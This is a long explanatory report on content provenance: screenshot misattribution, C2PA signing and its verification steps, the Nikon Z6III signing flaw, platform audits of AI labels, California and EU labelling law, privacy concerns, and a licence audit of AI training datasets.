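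Current AI models that accept images would probably make far fewer reading errors than Tesseract, but even perfect reading can't recover an address that was never on the screen. News articles may also be harder to trace than tweets in one way, since a tweet shows the author's name beside the text, while a screenshot of an article's fourth paragraph may not show the author or the newspaper.

The effect on AI systems is inferred, because the Canadian researchers measured Facebook posts and the screenshot script measured how well software extracts text. A text-only crawl leaves screenshots out. A developer who ran text recognition on images would get the newspaper's words, but would store them with the address of the page where the screenshot appeared. A chatbot that retrieved this text could credit a Facebook group for the newspaper's reporting.

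### Why people share screenshots when links work

Outside Canada, people often post screenshots even when they could post a link. According to Zaki and colleagues at Old Dominion University, their reasons include making jokes, preserving a post, and moving it to another platform. The researchers chose their own examples of each reason and didn't survey users, so their work doesn't show how common each one is.

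A screenshot can be better evidence than a link only when the original post has been deleted. The British royal family's account once called the groom, Jack Brooksbank, "Mr. Jacksbrook" in a wedding announcement. The account deleted the tweet, which broke any links to it, and posted a corrected one, but screenshots of the first version were already circulating. Zaki and colleagues describe this as a transfer of custody from the post's author to its readers.

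Screenshots also make mistakes harder to correct. The presenter Yalda Hakim tweeted incorrect information about the death of Queen Elizabeth, then apologised and deleted the tweet. People who saw only a screenshot of it would not have seen the apology. Charlie Sheen accidentally tweeted his phone number and deleted it almost immediately, but others had already taken screenshots. Zaki and colleagues also cite research on journalists who deleted old tweets to protect themselves from harassment. Deleting a tweet may not protect them if someone has a screenshot of it.

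A post can lose more of its history each time someone moves it to another platform. In one example, a Facebook account shared a screenshot of an Instagram post that was a screenshot of a tweet. To find the tweet, a Facebook user would have to read the username in the inner screenshot and search for it.

Critics who post a screenshot to withhold likes and views from a tweet also avoid notifying its author, which makes retaliation less likely.

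### Checking a fabricated screenshot

Jokes differ from the other reasons because the original post may never have existed. Free websites produce realistic fake tweets, and a browser's developer tools let anyone edit the text of a real page before taking a screenshot. The result can look exactly like a screenshot of a real post.

One example in Zaki and colleagues' study is a screenshot of a tweet under Elon Musk's name. Someone can check a screenshot like this by searching for its wording. *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* reports that the most efficient searches use only the first 50 characters of a tweet. Fact-checking sites may already have covered the tweet. If a search of the live web finds no match, the tweet may still be in a web archive, which stores dated copies of pages.

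Zaki and colleagues found no evidence on the live web or in web archives that Musk had posted the tweet. They concluded that it was satire, one of many fake tweets that circulated after Musk moved to buy Twitter in April 2022.

That conclusion is reasonable, but a failed search can't prove it. Archives save only some pages, and an author can delete a tweet before any archive copies it. How much a failed search means therefore depends on how likely a real tweet was to leave a copy. Suppose a checker starts out thinking that a screenshot is equally likely to be real or fake, and that a search for a fake tweet never finds a match. Then:

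P(real | no match) = P(no match | real) ÷ [P(no match | real) + 1]

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a screenshot has a 50% chance of being real before anyone searches for the tweet. If searches find 90% of real tweets from a very famous account, finding no match lowers that chance to about 9%. If they find only 10% of real tweets from an obscure account, finding no match lowers it only to about 47%. Musk is closer to the first case. A private person targeted by a fake tweet may be closer to the second, and would have a much harder time proving that they never wrote it.

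An earlier automated checker compared screenshots with Twitter's database instead of with archives, and was 83% accurate on a set of 100 screenshots. It couldn't check deleted tweets, and it relied on free access to Twitter's data, which ended in 2023.

A match can also mislead. One archived page contains a post by unusual_whales, the account that posts other outlets' news without links, and the post includes a screenshot of two tweets by other people. Someone who found the words of those tweets on that page would know that the screenshot existed when the archive saved the page, but would still have to find the original tweets to know whether anyone had posted them.

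## How C2PA signs a file, and the Nikon camera flaw

Verifying a screenshot means searching for an original that may no longer exist. C2PA avoids this search by attaching a signed record to a file when someone creates the file. In 2025, a flaw in a Nikon camera showed that a fake picture can get a valid record even when the cryptography works.

### Signing one photograph

Suppose the *Courier*'s photographer took the picture of the school tap with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera holds a private key, a secret number it uses to make signatures. Anyone can use the matching public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones.

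When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera saves the image and writes assertions, which are statements about the image. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, these can include the make of the camera and lens, the time and the place. One assertion gives the kind of picture, such as "Digital capture sampled from real life".

The camera then uses a hash to tie these statements to this particular image. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produces the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. The camera hashes the image, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest, and stores the result as another assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding.

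Next, the camera hashes every assertion, lists those hashes in a short document called a claim, and signs the claim. With H for the hash function and a₁ to aₙ for the assertions:

a₁ contains H(image)

claim = H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera writes into the file. One signature protects all of it because the signed claim contains a hash of each assertion, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the image. A change to the image or to any assertion would therefore cause a mismatch.

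The signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not who the signer is. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to a particular signer. A forger can make both a key and a certificate, so checking software also needs a trust list of the authorities it accepts. heise online's *Photo news* compares this to the padlock in a web browser, which depends on certificates in a similar way. C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025. The programme vets products before they appear on the official trust list, according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry.

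Under the current rules, the certificate used to sign a manifest belongs to the camera or software, not to the newspaper. A publisher that wants its own name in the manifest adds an identity assertion, which it signs with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for checking these assertions, but does not judge the quality or truth of what they publish. The second certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, but IPTC expects most of the expense to come from integrating the signing system into a newsroom's software. A paper as small as the *Courier* might well decide not to add its name.

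### Editing and checking the photograph

The *Courier*'s picture editor crops the photograph, so the camera's hash no longer matches the image. Editing software that supports C2PA adds a second manifest with a new hash, an assertion recording the crop, and a new signature. It also keeps the camera's manifest, because C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, treats each change as an addition to the existing record. If the editor changes only the record, for example by removing the location, C2PA's guidance provides for an "update manifest" that leaves the image's hash unchanged.

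The newspaper's website may then generate smaller copies for phones. These are different files with different hashes, so IPTC advises publishers to sign every version. It also warns them to check that their own web software isn't stripping the manifests.

When a reader opens the photograph in checking software, the software goes through roughly these steps, which C2PA sets out in the specification:

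1. It finds the most recent manifest and the claim inside it.
2. It checks the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate's authority on the trust list.
3. It checks when the signing took place and whether the authority has revoked the certificate, meaning cancelled it early.
4. It hashes the assertions and compares the results with the claim.
5. It checks the earlier manifests.
6. It hashes the image and compares the result with the hash in the most recent manifest.

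The reader doesn't have the uncropped picture, so these steps can't confirm that cropping was the only change. The reader has to trust that the editing software recorded everything it did.

The table shows how the checks respond to different kinds of interference.

| What someone does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Changes one pixel | The image doesn't match its hash |
| Changes the date in an assertion | The assertion doesn't match the claim |
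| Changes the date and rewrites the claim to match | The signature fails |
| Also signs the new claim with a home-made key | The signature works, but the certificate doesn't lead to a trusted authority |
| Deletes the manifest | There is nothing to check |
| Uses a C2PA camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen | Every check passes |

In the last row, the camera's signature is accurate in a sense, because the camera did take that photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect such cases with a 3D measurement that distinguishes a real subject from a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, Sony offers the service to photographers for still images only.

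### What a valid or missing manifest proves

A valid manifest shows who signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since, but everything else in the manifest is the signer's claim. A viewer who believes the assertion about "real life" is trusting that the manufacturer built the camera to write it only when it is true.

The record also goes back only as far as the first signature. If someone takes a screenshot of the *Courier*'s photograph and saves it from an editing program that supports C2PA, the new file can have a valid manifest that starts with the screenshot and contains nothing about the newspaper.

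Publishers sometimes shorten the record on purpose. The standard lets them redact sensitive details, such as the place where a source filmed something, but IPTC reports that many tools don't yet support this well. In the meantime, it recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher strips every existing manifest when it publishes a picture, then adds a new one with only the information it is willing to vouch for. This protects sources and photographers, but readers can no longer check the camera's signature and have to trust the publisher about where the picture came from.

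A missing manifest, like any other missing metadata, doesn't prove whether a picture is genuine, but someone may have deleted it to hide something. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add manifests to the images their AI tools make, so deleting one removes the statement that AI made the picture.

A missing manifest is weak evidence that a picture is fake if few genuine pictures have one. Suppose one genuine photograph in a hundred has a manifest and no fake does. A viewer who starts out thinking a picture is 50% likely to be genuine, and finds no manifest, should lower that estimate only to 49.7%. IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will eventually be a warning sign, which would require nearly all genuine pictures to have manifests and keep them. Treating it as a warning sign would also cast doubt on pictures from people who leave C2PA off for their own safety. The World Privacy Forum notes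 that missing C2PA data can already lower trust in systems that use it.

### Recovering a removed manifest

A publisher can prepare for the loss by storing a copy of the manifest in an online database. Checking software then needs a way to find that copy from the picture alone. C2PA calls this link a soft binding, and there are two kinds.

A watermark hides an identifier in the pixels. The software reads the identifier and looks up the manifest stored under it.

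A fingerprint is a short description of what a picture looks like, which the publisher's software calculates and stores with the manifest without changing the picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint barely changes if someone compresses the file. The checker calculates the fingerprint of the picture it has and searches for a close match, perhaps one that differs in no more than 6 of the 64 places. A looser limit would find more altered copies but also match more unrelated pictures. Cropping or rotating the picture would defeat this method, so practical systems need sturdier ones.

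According to IPTC, developers can build watermarks and fingerprints that survive cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots. A reader who finds the *Courier*'s photograph in a Facebook screenshot could then recover its manifest, if the newspaper had stored one.

But a recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one still in its file. If a platform has compressed the picture, it no longer matches the hash. The signature still shows that the manifest is authentic, but only the watermark or fingerprint connects the manifest to this picture, and both can produce false matches. IPTC suggests storing a small copy of the original for people to compare with the picture.

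Most companies keep their watermarking methods secret because people can use a published method to remove the mark. Adobe published its TrustMark system, and IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss. Because most methods are secret, a checker has to query every registered company's system to find out whether a picture has a watermark. One proposed solution is to add a simple open watermark that identifies which company to ask. As of July 2026, this was in C2PA's guidance but not in its standard.

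### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware, the software built into a camera, for its Z6III. Nikon said the camera was its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which signs photographs under the C2PA standard. The service is mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust.

About a week later a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera would sign pictures it shouldn't. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) describes how the mode could combine signed and unsigned photographs into a single authenticated image. Horshack first used the flaw to validate a photograph from a camera without a certificate. Later he got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

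Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. About two weeks later it told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, which included those of photographers who had used the service honestly. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's warning in the email that the credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

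The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. Revocation was supposed to make images already in circulation fail verification. C2PA's software included code to check for revocation, but the checking tools available at the time skipped that step by default. When Horshack forced them to perform it, his images failed. He then asked the developers of c2patool, one of the tools, to make the check automatic.

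The cryptography worked throughout. The signatures came from a genuine Nikon certificate, and the hashes matched the images. The camera failed first, when it accepted an outside image and signed it as its own photograph. The heise online article *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes this flaw as a way to bypass the authenticity check. The checking tools failed later by ignoring the revocation. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could to respond quickly, and hoped new firmware would fix the flaw and let the company issue certificates again.

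That doesn't seem to have happened. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) says the service was still disabled on 25 August 2026. Nikon released another firmware update for the camera in October, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't mention a C2PA fix or the return of the service.

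IPTC notes that Nikon's cameras use an older version of C2PA, but the problem extends beyond Nikon. In August 2026 Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the conformance programme's highest security rating. Any such system depends on stopping users from getting a device they hold to sign images they supply.

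### Signing text

A signed article would be more useful to language models than a signed photograph. Version 2.4 of the standard has three ways to embed a manifest in text, and *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectros* provides code for all of them. A web page can include the manifest in its HTML or link to it from there. In structured text, such as program code, the manifest goes in a comment or a block at the top.

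Plain text has no obvious place for the manifest, so C2PA stores it in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors, which normally set which form of the preceding character appears. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of the manifest as one selector. A 5,000-byte manifest (an invented but plausible size) would add 5,000 invisible characters, more than the visible characters in a 700-word article.

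This keeps the manifest with the text when someone copies and pastes all of it, which ordinary metadata can't do. But the hash covers the full text, so a reader who copies only two paragraphs will either leave the manifest behind or take one that no longer matches. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another piece of software, says the specification reserves this embedding method for cases where no other will work. C2PA's guidance also allows publishers to store the manifest separately, in an online repository.

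Unicode specialists object to the invisible characters. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, point out that the characters are valid but C2PA's use of them breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode's technical committee had already considered a proposal for invisible characters that declare the use of AI, and generally agreed with reviewers that such characters can interfere with searching and displaying text. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems. They suspect that the European Union's AI Act, which requires AI-generated text to be marked, may be one reason for the hurry. A later document from the Unicode Consortium proposes new definitions for Unicode 18.0 that cover "misplaced" invisible characters. If software developers take that as a reason to delete the characters, they will delete the manifests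 too.

Even a manifest that stays on the page may not reach a language model. Common Crawl's text-only files would not include a manifest stored in the HTML. A manifest encoded in invisible characters might get through, but a developer who cleans unusual characters out of the training text would remove it. If the *Millbrook Courier* signed its article, the blogger who retyped the claim would still publish it without the newspaper's manifest, and could sign the post with a valid signature of their own.

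Few organisations seem to sign text. IPTC lists it among the media that C2PA supports, but its examples of C2PA in public use are mainly cameras, image editors, AI tools and video, and none is specifically about text.

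## What platforms do with signed files, and what the law requires

People usually see a signed picture or video on a platform that didn't make it. In tests from October 2025 and March 2026, the large platforms often did not show users that a file was AI-generated, even when its metadata identified it as such. From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance records. The European Union instead puts its main duties on the companies that make and use AI generators.

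### One AI video on eight platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that its manifest contained the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the manifest, and none gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, by putting the label "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers had to click to open. The label didn't mention AI.

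One clip can't show how often a platform fails, and some of the companies had promised less than others. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use C2PA to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection to the standard. The removals are better evidence of what a platform usually does, because it probably runs most uploads through the same software.

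### Indicator's two audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test at about the same time. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

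In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table compares Indicator's results with the Post's.

| Platform | Label on the Post's video, October 2025 | Share of AI content labelled in Indicator's audit, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None | Not tested |
| Instagram | None | 14% (15 of 105 images) |
| LinkedIn | None | 67% |
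| Pinterest | None | 67% |
| Snapchat | None | Not tested |
| TikTok | None | About a third |
| X | None | Not tested |
| YouTube | In the description only | About half |

Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in October. Part of the increase may have come from Google's tools, which had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently. Labelling also depended on the device Indicator used to upload a file.

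In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026). The Post's video would probably have done better then.

### Why correctly marked images went unlabelled

An AI company can mark a picture correctly and the picture may still get no label, because the platform may look for the mark in a different place. IPTC maintains a standard list of terms for how a picture was made, including terms for AI-generated media. OpenAI and Google put the term inside a C2PA manifest. Meta AI puts it in an ordinary metadata field, outside any manifest. A platform that checks only manifests will miss the term in a picture from Meta AI.

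IPTC worked out from the March results which formats each platform seems to read. For the three platforms whose behaviour is clearest, the pattern looks like this:

| Source of the image | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (ordinary metadata field) | Label on some images | No label | Label |
| OpenAI (simple C2PA manifest) | No label | Label | Label |
| Google (more complex C2PA manifest) | No label | Label | No label |

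No company's images got a label on all three platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but LinkedIn missed Meta's images and Pinterest missed Google's. A platform would get that score on an evenly divided set if it labelled every image from two of the three companies and none from the third.

Google and OpenAI also use different versions of the C2PA specification, so a platform can support the standard and still miss one company's images. Meta's choice is odder because the company sits on the steering committee of the coalition that runs C2PA.

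IPTC recommends that AI tools write the term in both places. Going by the table, a picture marked both ways could get a label on all three platforms, though Instagram missed some images even in the format it reads. The ordinary field has no signature, so anyone can delete the term or add it to a genuine photograph.

### Kept, read and removed, or ignored

Indicator's audit counted labels, so it doesn't show whether the manifests survived. A platform can show a label and still delete the manifest, or keep the manifest in the file without showing a label.

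If the platform keeps the manifest, a crawler that saves the image file gets the whole signed record and can use it to identify the signer and check the signature. Users see a label only if the platform also reads the manifest and displays information from it.

If a platform reads the manifest and then removes it, a crawler can collect at most the text of a label. YouTube appears to have done this with the Post's video, though Google may have recognised the video in some other way. A crawler could have copied the label "Altered or synthetic content" from the description, but not OpenAI's name or anything it could verify. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, in which case there is no label to collect.

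A platform that ignores the manifest will still pass it on when it publishes the original file unchanged, and a crawler can then collect the manifest. If the platform makes a smaller copy, it will often lose the manifest.

Platforms were removing metadata from images before C2PA existed. IPTC (2016) tested how 15 social media sites treated ordinary metadata such as captions and copyright notices. A few kept the data without displaying it. Ten removed at least some of it from images that users downloaded, in some cases only when the site had resized the picture. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suggested that the sites' quality-control staff might not know their software was removing metadata.

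A crawler therefore gets signed evidence only when the manifest is still in the published file. It would have got none from any of the eight platforms in the Post's test. A crawler that saves only text never gets signed evidence, though it may save the words of a label.

### How many images have a manifest

Manifests are also rare on news sites. IPTC's Metawatch project downloads images from websites and checks their metadata. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), 15 of the 6,845 images (0.22%) in the crawl of 1 July 2026 had a manifest.

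The share of images with manifests rose from 0.10% on 3 June to 0.22% by 15 June. A few newly added sites, rather than rapid adoption, could explain the whole increase, because the number of images with manifests only rose from 5 to 15 while the sample grew from about 5,000 images to about 6,800.

Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. The others came from seven news sites: Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, the *Astana Times* in Kazakhstan, Mauriactu in Mauritania, Le Pays in Chad, 237actu in Cameroon, Livedoor News in Japan and the *Kathmandu Post* in Nepal. The sample seems to be mostly news sites from many countries. Without IPTC's images, the share falls to about 0.16%. IPTC doesn't explain in the results how it chooses the sites, so neither figure is a good estimate for the web as a whole.

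OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker is on the list, although Adobe's signature may cover an edited photograph that a camera signed first. Two of the 15 images failed the check, one because its certificate had expired and the other because it had been changed after signing. IPTC says the usual cause of such changes is a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of a site's files and often compresses them.

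The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that nearly all signed images are AI-generated, because Google's Pixel 10 is the only phone that signs photographs by default. Metawatch's numbers are too small to test this. If Goedecke is right, a developer could use manifests to keep some AI pictures out of a training set, but would miss any whose manifests had been removed. The developer would also have almost no signed photographs to replace them with.

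### California's rules for platforms

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), California plans to label all AI content as fake, label a large share of real content as real, and make platforms display the labels prominently.

The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 dealt with the first part. AB 853, which became law on 13 October 2025, added duties for platforms and for makers of cameras and phones. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. AB 2713 rewrote the section on platforms before it took effect, and SB 1000 changed the rules for AI companies with immediate effect.

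GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the current text of the platform section, which applies from 1 January 2027. A large platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes and show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera. It must also name the AI system or device and let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download.

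The platform must not, "to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" system provenance data or a digital signature. System provenance data describes the device or software used to make a file, or the file's authenticity, and can't reasonably be connected to a particular user.

According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), large platforms include social networks, file-sharing sites, stand-alone search engines and messaging services that let someone reach more than 100 people at once, if they had more than 2 million monthly users in the past year. All eight platforms in the Post's test would presumably qualify, but the *Millbrook Courier*'s website would not, so it could keep stripping manifests from its own photographs.

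Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* preserves the wording of AB 853, and comparing it with AB 2713 shows what changed. The ban on stripping data now also covers files that users download from a platform. The rules apply to data inside a file and to data "otherwise associated with" it, which could include a manifest in an online database that a watermark points to. If a platform offers provenance data as a download, it must use a format that makes the data hard to attach to unrelated content. Platforms don't have to keep or show personal information to meet their duties to display data and let users inspect it.

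The section that uses the word "knowingly" also requires platforms to look for provenance data. A company that found a manifest and published a copy without it would therefore find it hard to claim that it did not do so "knowingly", even if its software lost the manifest when resizing the picture. The phrase "technically feasible" may give companies more leeway. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the new protections as a ban on deleting a digital watermark, which makes them sound wider than AB 2713 is. A user who crops a picture or posts a screenshot of it does not break the platform rules.

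The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only days, a platform that broke the rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for a company like Meta. If the court also counted each stripped file, the total could be enormous.

If platforms obey the law, crawlers that save images could collect far more manifests from social media than they can now. But the rules for platforms don't require AI developers to keep the manifests in their training sets.

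### California's rules for AI companies and cameras

SB 1000 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system makes, as far as technically feasible. The rule previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists what the disclosure must contain: the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove. An ordinary manifest probably doesn't meet this requirement because taking a screenshot removes it, so companies may need a watermark as well.

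SB 1000 also requires AI companies to use a format that works with recognised industry standards. AB 853 had required platforms to read provenance data only if it was in a widely adopted format, but nothing had required AI companies to use one. In a statement included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, Senator Josh Becker warned that platforms might never read some marks for this reason. The new requirement alone would not have prevented the failures of March 2026, because Meta, Google and OpenAI were all using recognised formats. Preventing those failures depends on platforms reading more than one format, which the duty to detect "any provenance data" seems to require.

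An AI company must also give users a free tool for checking whether its system made a file. The original version of this requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Ten days later, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

GovBuddy reports that from 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they record. This could eventually make signed photographs more common, but only if people turn the feature on.

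### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that make AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Other parts of Article 50 require deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text (Slaughter and May, 2026).

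These duties began on 2 August 2026. According to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, a later law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

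| | California | EU, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI companies must mark | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| When marking became compulsory | 2 August 2026, with wider rules from 30 September | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones |
| Duties for platforms that only host content | Detect, display and don't knowingly strip, from 1 January 2027 | Apparently none |
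| Duties for camera makers | Offer a hidden disclosure, from 1 January 2028 | Apparently none |
| Penalty for failing to mark output | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

A social network that only hosts other people's pictures is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that made them. On that reading, if a company in Europe added a valid manifest to a picture, a platform could delete the manifest without breaking Article 50.

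The code of practice explains how companies can comply with Article 50. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary. Companies that don't sign it must still obey Article 50. The practical advantage of signing is that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026).

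According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the code calls for signatories to use several kinds of mark together, including digitally signed metadata. This makes sense given the upload tests, since a mark in the content itself might survive when a platform deletes the metadata. The code also covers text, which goes further than California's law. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already set out how it will mark text from Claude.

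The chairs of the European working group on marking and detection say that their rules are aligned with California's and that the Californian law helped them negotiate the code (California State Senate, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026).

### The case for mandates

The audits are the best argument for compulsory provenance rules. The companies that Indicator tested had all promised to label AI content, and several had helped run or develop the standard they failed to use. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results showed such voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

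An AI company gains little from marking its pictures if platforms ignore the marks, and a platform gains little from reading marks that few files have. One law can require both, as California's does.

Katz (2026) argues that provenance metadata might have reduced the harm in several well-known cases. One was a fake recording, spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Another was a set of pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift that got over 45 million views on X in less than a day. Katz is head of policy at Encypher, a company that works on provenance, so he has a professional interest in these laws.

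Metadata is hard to rely on in these cases, because someone trying to swing an election can choose a tool that adds no mark, or delete the mark before posting. The Post noted that even a version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials at the time. A mandate would do more for the much larger number of AI pictures that people post without meaning to deceive anyone, which are also mostly what a crawler would collect.

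Partial labelling may even mislead people. Becker's statement warns that visible labels can imply that anything unlabelled is authentic. SB 1000 no longer requires AI companies to offer users a visible label, although platforms will still have to display what they find in the file. Ball makes nearly the opposite complaint about Europe, where an AI company can comply fully with Article 50(2) using a mark that only software can read, so a person who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

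### The privacy objection

WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, broadly supports transparency rules for AI. Its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines how the records used to provide that transparency could also expose journalists, activists and filmmakers.

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes at length a scenario from the report about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA software. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. By default, it adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to stop this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom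 group abroad, but the file contains her name.

The software in this story works as designed, and the filmmaker hasn't used AI. WITNESS also describes risks that remain even when a file doesn't name anyone. Someone could map a photographer's movements by collecting the times, places and device identifiers from months of their published work, even if no single file reveals much. Checking a file can also leave a record of who checked it.

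The group worries more that a government could require people to provide identity details before they publish. The C2PA standard already allows identity assertions, some of which have legitimate uses, so it would not need to change for this to happen. The World Privacy Forum raises a similar concern. C2PA's guidance calls for creators to opt in, but the companies and governments that use the standard can override that guidance.

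California's law addresses part of this objection. Platforms don't have to display personal information, and AI companies' checking tools generally can't reveal it without the person's consent. But the ban on stripping covers digital signatures, which the law defines as identifying the user or entity that vouches for the data, so a platform might have to keep a signature that names someone. The law doesn't require platforms to remove personal information, and it would not have helped the filmmaker, who sent her clip directly to the press freedom group. It also doesn't address the risk that details that are harmless on their own could identify someone when combined.

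Platforms may find it awkward to remove only a name from a file's metadata. Today they protect users by deleting all the metadata, which is crude but effective. Cutting the filmmaker's name out of a signed manifest would make the check fail, so a platform would have to use C2PA's redaction procedure.

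## The audit of licences and sources in AI training datasets

Training datasets can lose their records much as photographs do. A dataset usually starts with a page that names its creators, the source of its text and its licence, which sets out how others may legally use it. Other people then copy the dataset, merge it with more data and upload the result elsewhere. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, checked the records of 1,858 text datasets. The main hosting sites listed no licence for about 70% of them.

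### How the auditors traced each dataset

The datasets came from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers use example conversations and tasks to make a model more helpful. Some collections have a single dataset, while the Flan Collection has 450. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, describe how they traced each licence:

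1. They collected every licence listed for the dataset on GitHub (which hosts code), Hugging Face (which hosts models and datasets) and Papers with Code (a catalogue of research), along with any in the dataset's own paper or collection.
2. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, and not just to the code that came with it.
3. They recorded the type of licence, or "Unspecified" if they found none.
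4. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require credit, or require anyone who adapts the data to keep the same licence, a condition called share-alike. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

Volunteers also went through about 500 academic papers to find where the text had originally come from. Encyclopedias supplied text for about 22% of the datasets and social media for 16%. The text in 7% came from web pages that the dataset creators hadn't identified.

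The auditors accepted the licences that the datasets' creators stated. They didn't check whether the creators had the right to license all the text in their datasets, which often include other people's work.

### How many licences were missing or wrong

The paper's summary gives an omission rate of over 70% and an error rate of over 50%. The omission rate is about right for all three sites, but recalculating the error rate from the paper's counts shows that it depends on how an error is defined.

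| Share of datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| No licence listed, but the auditors found one | 47% | 48% | 42% |
| Site and auditors disagree, counting missing licences | 57% | 65% | 46% |
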